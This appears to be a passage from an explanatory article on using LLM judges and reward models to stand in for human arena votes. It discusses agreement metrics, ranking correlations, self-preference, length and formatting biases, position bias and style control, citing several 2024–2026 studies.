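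In ordinary arenas, each visitor writes a prompt and judges the answers alone, so the votes have no overlap, meaning that no two people label the same item. From these votes, a developer can measure how often a judge agrees with voters, but not how often two voters would agree on the same battle. Without that figure, a developer who sees 70% agreement can't tell whether the judge is poor or the battles are close. A practical compromise is to collect one label on each of many battles and a second label on a random subset.

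It is also hard to test whether an LLM judge could replace a human annotator when the annotators have few items in common. *AltRA-Test* (2026), designed for cases where each person labels only a few items, compares agreement among people with agreement in a panel that includes the LLM. The test fails when people barely agree, because even an LLM whose labels carry no information can then pass. The paper recommends a human agreement score of at least 0.2.

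People should also label items before they see the judge's verdict. When voters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning. The voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Labels collected that way would overstate agreement. *CheckerBench* (2026), a test of AI-written tools for finding software bugs, hid the judge's labels and explanations until three people had labelled every item independently.

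### Why consistency is not enough

A model judge can give the same verdict every time and still disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, grade 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each model graded every answer three times.

LLaMA-3-8B gave the same grade all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human grade were only 0.28 and 0.34. Human disagreement can't explain the weak match, because the average correlation between two human graders was 0.97. LLaMA-3-8B graded answers 23 points higher than people did on average. The answers came from a small GPT-2 model and both judges were also small, so these correlations don't show how stronger judges would perform.

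Norman and colleagues found a similar problem in pairwise comparisons. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the judges they tested for consistency, scoring 0.992 out of 1 on MT-Bench. But it changed its verdict on 19% of the items when the two answers swapped places, which running it again in the same order would not have revealed. They had also set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from their output, so high repeatability was expected.

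## Checking an automated ranking against the voted one

A developer usually wants to know which model people prefer overall, and a proxy that often mispredicts individual votes can still get that right. To test this, researchers rank a set of models with the proxy and compare that ranking with the one from votes. How closely the two agree depends less on how many votes the proxy gets wrong than on whether its errors favour particular models.

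### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in 600 of 1,000 battles. One automated judge gets a random 30% of the battles wrong. It gives 180 of A's wins to B and 120 of B's wins to A, so A ends with 540 wins, and its lead shrinks from about 70 Arena points to 28. A second judge gets only 12% of the battles wrong, but all 120 errors favour B, leaving A with 480 wins and B ahead.

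The judge that matches 88% of the votes therefore gets the order wrong, while the one that matches 70% gets it right. Collecting more verdicts helps only the judge whose errors are random:

| Verdicts | Chance that the judge with random errors puts B ahead | Chance that the biased judge puts B ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 90% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

Random errors cut A's margin over an even split from 10 percentage points to 4, so the judge needs about six times as many verdicts as one without errors to detect A's lead as reliably. A developer can usually afford the extra verdicts, which cost a few cents or less each.

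Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, define judge bias as the score a model would get from the judge minus the score it would get from people. Write *b* for the model's true win rate, *p* for the share of its wins that the judge confirms and *q* for the share of its losses that the judge confirms. Then

bias = (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*b*.

The first term counts losses that the judge turns into wins, and the second counts wins that it turns into losses. In the example, the second judge confirms 80% of A's wins and all of A's losses, so its bias against A is 0.12. A judge's bias can change the ranking only if it differs between models.

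A high rate of agreement with voters puts only a loose limit on this bias. If a judge matches a share *r* of votes and all its errors favor the same side, a model's win rate can be off by 1 − *r* in either direction. The judge is then certain to rank two models correctly only if their true win rates differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 30 percentage points for a judge with 85% agreement. A lead of 10 Arena points corresponds to a difference of 1.4 percentage points, so a judge would need more than 99% agreement on each of two models this close to guarantee their order. Dorner and colleagues give the same 99% figure for leading models in general. This is a worst case, and real errors partly cancel, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show by how much.

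They also prove that a judge can reverse a ranking completely. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers to grade two better models. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks every correction as a mistake, so A scores 95 and B, the better model, scores 90. In a more realistic test, they graded the ten best models on the knowledge test MMLU using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, and the order changed a great deal.

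*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too, and underrated stronger ones. They overrated models from their own provider or family the most. These tests used questions with right answers, which most arena prompts lack, but a judge would distort a ranking in the same way if it shared a preference with some models and not with voters.

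### Two correlations and their blind spot

Researchers usually summarize the match between two rankings with Spearman's or Kendall's correlation. Spearman's uses the distance *d* between a model's places in the two rankings. For *n* models,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Kendall's tau, as before, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Both correlations are 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. A common variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties. If voters put five models in the order A, B, C, D, E, two imperfect proxies would score as follows:

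| Proxy's order | Pairs in the wrong order | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, E, D | 2 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| E, A, B, C, D | 4 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Spearman's correlation squares the difference between each model's two ranks, so moving one model from last place to first lowers it a lot. Kendall's tau is easier to interpret because (1 + tau)/2 is the share of model pairs that the automated ranking puts in the same order as the voted one. For example, a tau of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs are in the same order.

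Neither correlation takes account of how far apart the models' scores are. In a long list most pairs are far apart and easy to order, and they outnumber the close pairs at the top that developers care about. Suppose a proxy puts the eight best models in exactly the reverse order and all the others in their correct places:

| Models in the ranking | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.02 | −0.24 |
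| 20 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 0.984 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Suppose an automated score ranks forty models in the same order as the human vote, except that it reverses the top eight. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is still 0.984, yet anyone using the score to choose the best of those eight would do better, on average, by picking at random.

The spread of the scores has a similar effect. If a proxy's scores differ from the voted ones by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the voted scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the ordinary correlation between the two sets is 0.98. If the voted scores have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation is 0.71, although the proxy is just as accurate.

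### What AutoEval's test covers

Arena tested AutoEval, its reward-model system, on models absent from the reward model's training data. It trained the reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026, used AutoEval to score all the new models released after that date, and compared the results with the voted scores. The ranking correlation was above 0.98, and most of the automated scores fell well within the confidence intervals of the voted ones.

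This is a sound design because it matches how Arena uses AutoEval. But Arena doesn't say which correlation it calculated. If the test had forty models and the correlation was Spearman's, the top eight could have been in reverse order. If it was Kendall's, at most 7 of the 780 pairs of models were in the wrong order. That is a much stronger result, though the top four could still have been reversed.

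Arena also tested AutoEval on head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, which gives more useful figures. AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. Arena gives no accuracy figure for gaps under 10 points, but it says votes cannot separate models within 5 points of each other.

The 90% figure is ambiguous too. If it covers every pair more than 10 points apart, it includes the easy pairs more than 15 points apart, and accuracy between 10 and 15 points could be much lower. Suppose 100 pairs were more than 10 points apart, and 80 of them were more than 15 apart. If AutoEval made ten errors, all among the other 20 pairs, its overall accuracy would be 90%, but it would be right on only half of those 20.

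The top of the text leaderboard shows how much this matters. In IT之家's table for the week ending 6 September 2026, the ten leading models scored between 1492 and 1507. They form 45 pairs:

| Gap between the voted scores | Pairs | Pairs the votes can separate | AutoEval's published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15 points | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 11 to 15 points | 10 | 8 | over 90% |
| 6 to 10 points | 14 | 6 | none |
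| 0 to 5 points | 21 | 0 | none |

The third column, calculated from the rounded figures in the table, counts pairs whose gap exceeds the 95% margin on the difference. The published accuracy covers only ten of the 45 pairs. Eight of them compare the top two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 (High), with the models in seventh to tenth place. The other two compare Claude Fable 5.1, in third place, with the models in ninth and tenth. At 90% accuracy, AutoEval would get about one of the ten wrong.

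AutoEval is meant for new models. Two of the ten leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had joined the leaderboard only that week. For each, the published accuracy covers two of its nine comparisons with the others.

The six pairs in the third row matter most for judging AutoEval. Votes can separate these models, so AutoEval could be right or wrong about their order, but Arena has not reported how often it is right for pairs that far apart. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models from a large pool before a full round of voting. The test supports that use, but it does not show that AutoEval can pick the leader.

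### Five prompted judges on 4,000 battles

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (November 2026), Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim had five language models judge 4,000 old arena battles, then compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the votes on the same battles. All 60,000 judgments, including a trial run and repeats, cost about $157, so most developers could afford to repeat the test.

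The battles came from a public set of about 136,000 that LMArena collected between April and July 2025. Han and Kim kept only single-question conversations in which the voter chose a winner. They selected nine models from five companies, which formed 33 pairs with about 120 battles each. Each judge evaluated every battle in both answer orders, and the result counted as a tie if the two verdicts differed.

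The study was preregistered, which means that Han and Kim fixed their predictions and analysis before collecting the results. They made four predictions:

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judges miss many votes but rank models well | Median kappa below 0.6 and median tau above 0.8 | Failed: kappa 0.22, tau 0.67 |
| Conclusions that two judges share are more often right | Higher precision than with one judge | Held: 90% against 80% |
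| Judges don't need many more verdicts than an arena needs votes | At most twice as many in the median case | Held for four of the five judges |
| Judges miss the same votes | More often than independent errors would | Held: 15.8% of battles against 3.5% |

They departed from the plan twice. After seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges, they dropped a sixth judge, an open-weight model, because they had not opened an account to run it. This did not cause the first prediction to fail, because even a perfect sixth judge would have raised the median tau only to 0.78. They also changed the rule for combining the judges into a majority vote, which doesn't affect any of the predictions.

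The rankings varied widely between judges:

| Judge | Kappa | Kendall | Spearman | Pairs in the voted order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 21 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 32 |

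Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was low for every judge. Kappa and the judges' tie rates together imply that Flash-Lite and Haiku matched the voter roughly 70% of the time when they picked a winner. They still put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the right order, so most of their errors canceled out. Luna matched the voter about 54% of the time, and its ranking was close to random.

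The two larger Anthropic models matched voters less well than the cheaper Haiku did. Less consistent judging doesn't explain the gap, since Opus reached the same verdict in both answer orders 89% of the time and Haiku 83%. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but did not test this.

More verdicts did not help the judges whose preferences differed from the voters'. Han and Kim took 23 pairs in which voters preferred one model by at least 60% to 40%. They repeatedly drew random samples of 25, 50 or 100 verdicts to find how many were needed to reach the voters' conclusion at least 95% of the time. Flash-Lite and Haiku needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on 8. But Sonnet missed the 95% threshold at every sample size on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. On those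 pairs, the judge's win rate for the voters' preferred model was below 50% or too close to it.

### What a second judge adds

A developer without votes might check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheap judges, on the 23 pairs for which the votes gave a statistically significant winner:

| Judges | Pairs with a significant result | Results that match the votes |
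|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Luna and either of the others agree | 8 | 7 |

Average precision rose from 80% to 90%, but only because the second judge filtered out Luna's mistakes. That left the developer with an answer for 8 of the 23 pairs. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite didn't improve precision because both were wrong about the same pair. Without votes, a developer who sees two judges agree can't tell whether one has caught the other's errors or both have made the same one.

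The three cheap judges also missed the same votes far more often than expected by chance. In 15.8% of the battles in which all three picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter. They may share a bias, but the overlap could also arise because each battle has only one vote. If 30% of people would choose the less popular answer, three judges that always pick the more popular one will all miss the same 30% of votes. Individual voters' quirks matter less when results are averaged over each pair's battles, and in those averages the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion.

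### Which companies the judges favoured

Some of the judges' errors were systematic. For each company, Han and Kim calculated how much higher its models scored with a judge than with voters, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. A difference of +0.10 would turn an even match into a 60% win rate, equivalent to a lead of about 70 Arena points.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
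|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | +0.07 | +0.09 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −0.10 | +0.13 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.25 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Flash-Lite | −0.11 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.11 | −0.06 |

The Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite judges favoured their own company's models, while the Haiku judge marked down its own company's models. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, but the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked it fourth.

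These differences reflect both preference and noise. Voters ranked the three Anthropic models lowest, and a judge that guesses pulls weak models up towards a 50% win rate, so some of Luna's apparent preference for Anthropic may be guesswork. Guessing is a poor explanation for Luna's low marks for the Mistral and Alibaba models, which voters placed in the middle.

Luna may also have done poorly because it ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used a low level of reasoning. Haiku also ran without reasoning and did well, so the setting doesn't fully explain Luna's result, though some models may depend on reasoning more than others. The apparent benefit of a second judge depends entirely on Luna.

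The study was also limited to one set of instructions, written in English, although at least 37% of the battles were in other languages, and it left out ties. With only nine models, the correlation alone can't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Han and Kim simulated judges that made random errors at the same rates as the real judges, and every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. The table of company preferences is better evidence of bias.

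### Why the two tests disagree

Part of the gap between AutoEval's correlation of more than 0.98 and the median tau of 0.67 comes from the choice of measure. The best two judges had a Spearman correlation of 0.967, which in a ranking of nine models means that two pairs of neighbours were swapped. One swap would give 0.983. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for 0.967 on nine models is about 0.84 to 0.99, so the best prompted judges may have done as well as AutoEval.

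The two tests also differ in how many votes they rest on. Han and Kim's ranking uses about 890 votes per model, while models on Arena's text leaderboard usually have several thousand, and many have tens of thousands. By the simple formula, 890 votes give a margin of ±23 Arena points, so even a perfect proxy could disagree with Han and Kim's ranking because the votes had put two models in the wrong order.

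The spread of the models is a less convincing explanation. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 50 Arena points even after allowing for the missing ties, and Opus and Luna failed to reach the voters' conclusion on many pairs at least that far apart. Arena reports no errors by AutoEval on pairs more than 15 points apart, so close scores can't explain the difference.

Training is the most likely reason. AutoEval's reward model learned from past arena votes, while Han and Kim's judges received a short instruction to choose the answer that better served the user's request, and each judge applied it differently. Flash-Lite's and Haiku's choices happened to match the voters' preferences more closely than the other judges' choices did. But neither test compares trained and prompted proxies on the same models and votes, so the size of this effect is unknown. Arena was also testing its own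 product and chose which results to publish, while Han and Kim had committed to their thresholds in advance.

### Changing the judge, the prompts or the calculation

Larger studies show which parts of a prompted judge affect the ranking most. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 set-ups. Eight were reward models, and the other 40 paired each of ten language models with each of four kinds of instruction. Each set-up scored 63 models' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, and *JuStRank* compared the resulting rankings with Arena's voted ranking for difficult English prompts.

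The best set-up, Qwen2.5-72B grading answers from "very bad" to "very good", reached a tau of 0.83, which means that about 91% of pairs were in the right order. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, as did GPT-4o. The choice of language model had the largest effect on tau, followed by the kind of instruction:

| Instruction to the judge | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Grade the answer from 0 to 100 | 0.75 |
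| Grade the answer in words on a five-step scale | 0.74 |
| Compare the answer with an anchor model's | 0.71 |
| Say whether the answer is good, scored by the probability of "yes" | 0.68 |

The best instruction also depended on the judge. GPT-4o, for example, did unusually well when told to compare answers with the anchor's. The method of turning scores into a ranking, such as averaging them or fitting a Bradley–Terry model, made no significant difference.

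Gera and colleagues also found that many judges exaggerate the gaps between models. Where voters preferred the stronger model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to pick it more than 90% of the time. One possible reason is that a judge applies a single standard, while standards vary among voters. If 65% of voters preferred model A's answer on each prompt, a judge that always sided with the majority would give A every win. This would overstate A's win rate but still rank the models correctly. In the study, judges that exaggerated more tended to rank models better.

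Bias for or against particular models had the opposite effect. The more a judge's bias varied from model to model, the worse its ranking was. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They underrated the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the voted ranking but had a median rank of 38th among the judges.

Gera and colleagues removed the effect of exaggeration before measuring bias, but Han and Kim did not. In Han and Kim's table of companies, Flash-Lite and Haiku raised the scores of Google's and OpenAI's models, which included the four that voters liked best, and lowered the scores of Anthropic's, which voters liked least. Both judges may only have exaggerated the voters' preferences, so Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks. Exaggeration can't explain why Opus and Sonnet raised the scores of Anthropic's models,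 however.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, changed one part of the process at a time while ranking 18 models. Some changes had a very large effect on the Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Higher correlation | Lower correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Arena-Hard prompts, choice of A or B | GPT-4o, 0.94 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.66 |
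| Prompts | Qwen 2.5 72B, choice of A or B | Arena-Hard, 0.84 | AlpacaEval, 0.49 |
| Form of verdict | GPT-4o, AlpacaEval prompts | Choice of A or B, 0.88 | Five-step comparison, 0.66 |
| Calculation | Grades by Llama 3.1 70B, AlpacaEval prompts | Bradley–Terry, 0.88 | Median grade, 0.18 |

The last row seems to contradict Gera and colleagues, who found that the calculation hardly mattered. It matters when a judge gives almost every answer the same grade. The models' median grades are then nearly identical, but comparing the grades prompt by prompt preserves the small differences. For A-or-B verdicts, Gao and colleagues also found that the Bradley–Terry model and win rates gave nearly the same ranking.

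Their results include exceptions to their claim that Arena-Hard's prompts always gave a better match to the voted ranking than AlpacaEval's. When they had Llama 3.1 70B grade answers one at a time and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the correlation with the voted ranking was 0.88 using AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.72 using Arena-Hard's. A set of prompts that works well with one judge and one form of verdict may not work well with another. They recommend using more prompts and fewer comparisons per prompt when the number of verdicts is fixed.

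Gao and colleagues also measured how well judges rank models of similar strength. They calculated a version of Kendall's tau that counts only pairs of models that are within a chosen number of Arena points of each other and whose confidence intervals don't overlap. The second condition excludes pairs that the votes themselves can't separate. Almost every judge did much worse as the gaps narrowed. With AlpacaEval's prompts and GPT-4o as judge, tau fell by about 0.25 for pairs within roughly 40 points. Tau over all pairs was about 0.75 with A-or-B verdicts, so a fall of 0.25 would leave about three in four close pairs in the right order.

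Both studies compared tests of single verdicts with tests of whole rankings, and the two kinds of test often favoured different judges. In one comparison, Gao and colleagues used the same prompts, answers and human choices for both tests, and the order of the judges still changed considerably. A developer who picks a judge for its accuracy on single battles may therefore miss the one that ranks models best.

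### What a reported correlation should come with

The first question is whether the test models are newer than the proxy's training data. If a developer splits old battles at random into training and test sets, the same models appear in both, and the proxy can do well by learning which models voters like. AutoEval's test avoids this, but it ran for only three months after the training votes ended, so it can't show how quickly the reward model goes out of date. The problem also affects prompted judges. Han and Kim acknowledge that some of the judges may have seen their battles in training, since the battles had been public since 2025.

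A report should list results for close pairs separately, in bands such as gaps of 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 15 points, and give the number of pairs in each band. Without that number, even a perfect record is hard to interpret. If a proxy orders 30 independent pairs correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 10%. The real uncertainty is larger because pairs of models are not independent, since one overrated model affects every pair it belongs to. The report should also say how many of the pairs the votes can separate, because the votes give no reliable order for checking the proxy on the others.

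The correlation needs a confidence interval. Han and Kim redrew their battles at random 1,000 times and found a 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.72 for the median tau of 0.67. This interval accounts for noise in the votes and verdicts but not for the choice of models, which can matter more when there are few of them. The approximation used above for nine models treats the tested models as a random sample. For a Spearman correlation of 0.93 on 18 models, typical of Gao and colleagues' better judges, it gives an interval of about 0.81 to 0.97. For a correlation of 0.98 on 40 models, it gives about 0.96 to 0.99. A proxy could reverse the order of the top ten models and still have a correlation within that last range.

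## Where judges favour what voters do not

Collecting more verdicts from a judge averages out its random errors but not its preferences. A preference makes the judge a worse proxy for voters only if they don't share it equally. For example, if the judge and the voters favour long answers to the same degree, length causes no error in the ranking.

### Own answers and those of sibling models

*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026), published on 30 September 2026, reports that LLM judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. Twelve models judged 1,460 English text battles from 2026, according to the summary in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. Most also favoured the answers of sibling models.

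If voters chose a model's answer in 40% of its battles, a 70% increase would mean that the model chose its own answer in 68% when acting as judge. Ignoring ties, that would raise its score by about 200 Arena points, far more than the gaps between leading models.

The judges also agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The judges may share a preference that voters lack. But, as with the three cheap judges in Han and Kim's study, they may instead have chosen the answer most people would prefer, and one vote per battle is too few to tell.

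### Separating self-preference from quality

A strong model acting as a judge should often favour its own answers, because they are often better. Comparing its choices with those of voters, as Arena did, accounts for this difference in quality, but voters can miss factual errors. Other researchers have used different measures of quality.

*Play Favorites* (2025) estimates how much higher a judge scores its own answers than other models' answers, after adjusting for expert ratings of each answer's quality. In data covering more than 5,000 answers and nine judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted reference judgments.

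*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) examines self-preference on tasks such as mathematics, where each question has a correct answer. Much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified because those answers were correct. But when a strong model's own answer was wrong, the model was especially likely to choose it anyway.

Some apparent self-preference is poor judgment. A judge that got a question wrong may accept the same mistake from any model. In January 2026, researchers compared how often judges chose their own wrong answers with how often they chose other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 queries, 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

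### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, 2026) tried to hold quality constant without human labels. Twenty models each answered 100 prompts from AlpacaEval, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equally good if their average grades differed by at most 0.25. Grading all 2,000 answers cost $78, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human graders.

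Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model twice chose a designated answer when both answers came from other models:

| Judge | Own answer chosen twice | Baseline | Self-preference, in percentage points |
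|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. More capable models were not reliably fairer.

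A judge that scores near zero isn't always fair. The baseline counts each pair of answers twice, designating each answer in turn, so it equals half the share of pairs in which the judge is consistent. Llama 3.2 3B was therefore consistent in only about 1.4% of pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 21%. Yang and colleagues screen out judges that can't recognize a much better answer, but their table still includes models this inconsistent.

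For the same reason, the baseline does not remove the effect of a judge's preference for a particular style, although Yang and colleagues designed it to do so. A judge that favours long answers and also writes them will seem to favour its own answers, while the baseline stays at half the judge's consistency rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score may mean that it favours a style it doesn't write in. A developer using the judge gets a distorted ranking whether or not style is the cause, but correcting for style would help only if it is.

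The pairs were also only roughly equal in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when grading the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point threshold. Three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and they agreed with the automated method on whether two answers were equal in 79.8% of pairs. The researchers chose hard cases for this check, so agreement may be higher on ordinary pairs.

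### Why self-preference varies, and what reduces it

One possible cause of self-preference is that models recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own text from other text better than chance without special training. When the researchers fine-tuned models to change this ability, self-preference rose and fell with it.

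Judges' preference for their own output is small in some settings. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) found little or no self-preference when four models revised text under instructions that could be checked. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The scores depended on the judge's character, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Arena prompts are usually more open-ended than checkable instructions, so Guey and Bougault's result may not apply to them.

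The simplest remedy is not to let a judge score its own company's models, but this can discard much of the data. It would have removed 31% to 63% of the arena battles in Han and Kim's sample. The judge could also still favour another company's models, as GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's.

Yang and colleagues instead changed the instructions. The judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the verdict. They wanted to keep one attractive feature, such as familiar formatting, from influencing the whole judgment. The change reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in the most biased models. A reduction of that size would still leave LongCat with about 21 of its 31 points. The comparison method graded each answer on its own, so some of the improvement may come from showing the judge both answers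 side by side.

### Length and formatting

Judges differ in whether they prefer long answers. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on pairs that included shorter and expanded versions of an answer. On a scale where zero means no preference, Llama and two Gemini models scored between +0.24 and +0.44 in favour of longer answers. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter answers, at −0.12. When the shorter answer was cut off, all five judges chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time.

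Whether judges pick longer or shorter answers can also depend on the task. Fronset's *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026) reports results from the company's own benchmark. When models generated research queries, the answers judges picked averaged 1,617 tokens and the others 1,908. When models checked such queries, the picked answers averaged 1,565 tokens and the others 1,375. When models extracted factual claims, the picked answers were more than twice as long as the others. These averages don't prove a bias for or against length because they don't control for quality, and the better models may write more on some tasks.

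Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Most judges preferred text with markdown (headings, bold type and lists) to plain prose. The bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, depending on the model.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a preprint in which researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University measured the effect by rewriting answers and checking whether the verdict changed. GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases when answers were rewritten as comprehensive lists, and in 36.6% when their length changed. The average reversal rate across five presentation features was 28.6%.

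These rates measure how strongly presentation affects a judge, but not how far the judge departs from voters, who also respond to presentation. Measuring that gap would require showing people the same rewritten pairs. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer judges may behave differently.

Better instructions can raise agreement for some judges. Soumik compared nine strategies for reducing bias, and the largest gains were 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were not statistically significant. With the best strategy, Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per verdict, while Claude reached 69.5% at about $0.015. The difference in agreement is too small to show that Flash is the better judge.

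### Position

Judges are now biased less by the order of the answers than by their style. Soumik measured a position bias of at most 0.04 in any of the five judges. In Han and Kim's study of current models, judges gave the same verdict in 78.5% to 89.4% of battles when the answers swapped places. GPT-4 did so in 65% of cases in 2023, but that test used pairs chosen to be especially similar.

A judge can be inconsistent without favouring either position overall. Suppose swapping the order of the answers changes 14% of its verdicts. If the judge picks whichever answer is shown first in half of those battles and whichever is shown second in the other half, its net position bias is zero, but those 14% of battles still have no stable verdict.

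High repeatability can hide a judge's sensitivity to answer order, as it did for Qwen 3 8B. When Han and Kim had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judge 500 battles three times, its combined verdict from both answer orders was the same every time for each battle. Yet across the full sample, swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict in about 14% of battles.

### Taking style out of the score

A developer can also correct for style when computing the scores, without changing the judge's instructions. Arena does this with human votes and calls it style control, while length-controlled AlpacaEval does it with a judge's verdicts. Both add the style of the answers to the formula that predicts which model wins.

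Let *p* be the chance that model A's answer beats model B's, *x* the difference in length between the two answers, and θ a model's strength on a natural-log scale. The formula becomes

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θ(A) − θ(B) + β*x*.

Without the last term, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The software estimates β, the apparent effect of length, together with the models' strengths. It can separate the two because the same two models are compared on many prompts, and A's answer is much longer on some of them than on others. Arena's version also has terms for headings, bold type and lists.

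The ranking then uses only the θ values and drops β*x*, so the scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length. Suppose A wins 60% of its battles with B, a lead of 70 Arena points. If A's answers are typically one unit longer and β is 0.25, length accounts for 43 of those points. The remaining 27 points correspond to an expected win rate of 54% for A when the answers are equally long.

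AlpacaEval's version differs in that it estimates a separate length effect for each model's comparison with the anchor, limits the influence of extreme differences in length, and includes a term for the difficulty of each instruction. Dubois and colleagues tested it by telling one model to write more concisely or at greater length. The model's ordinary win rate ranged from 23% to 64%, but its corrected win rate ranged only from 42% to 52%. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

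The correction can also remove credit for real quality, because the fit measures only whether longer answers win more often, not why. A longer answer may win because it includes a useful example or covers a case the shorter one missed. Suppose that, in the example above, 0.10 of β comes from a taste for length itself and 0.15 from useful material that longer answers tend to contain. The correction then takes 43 points from A, 26 of which came from that useful material.

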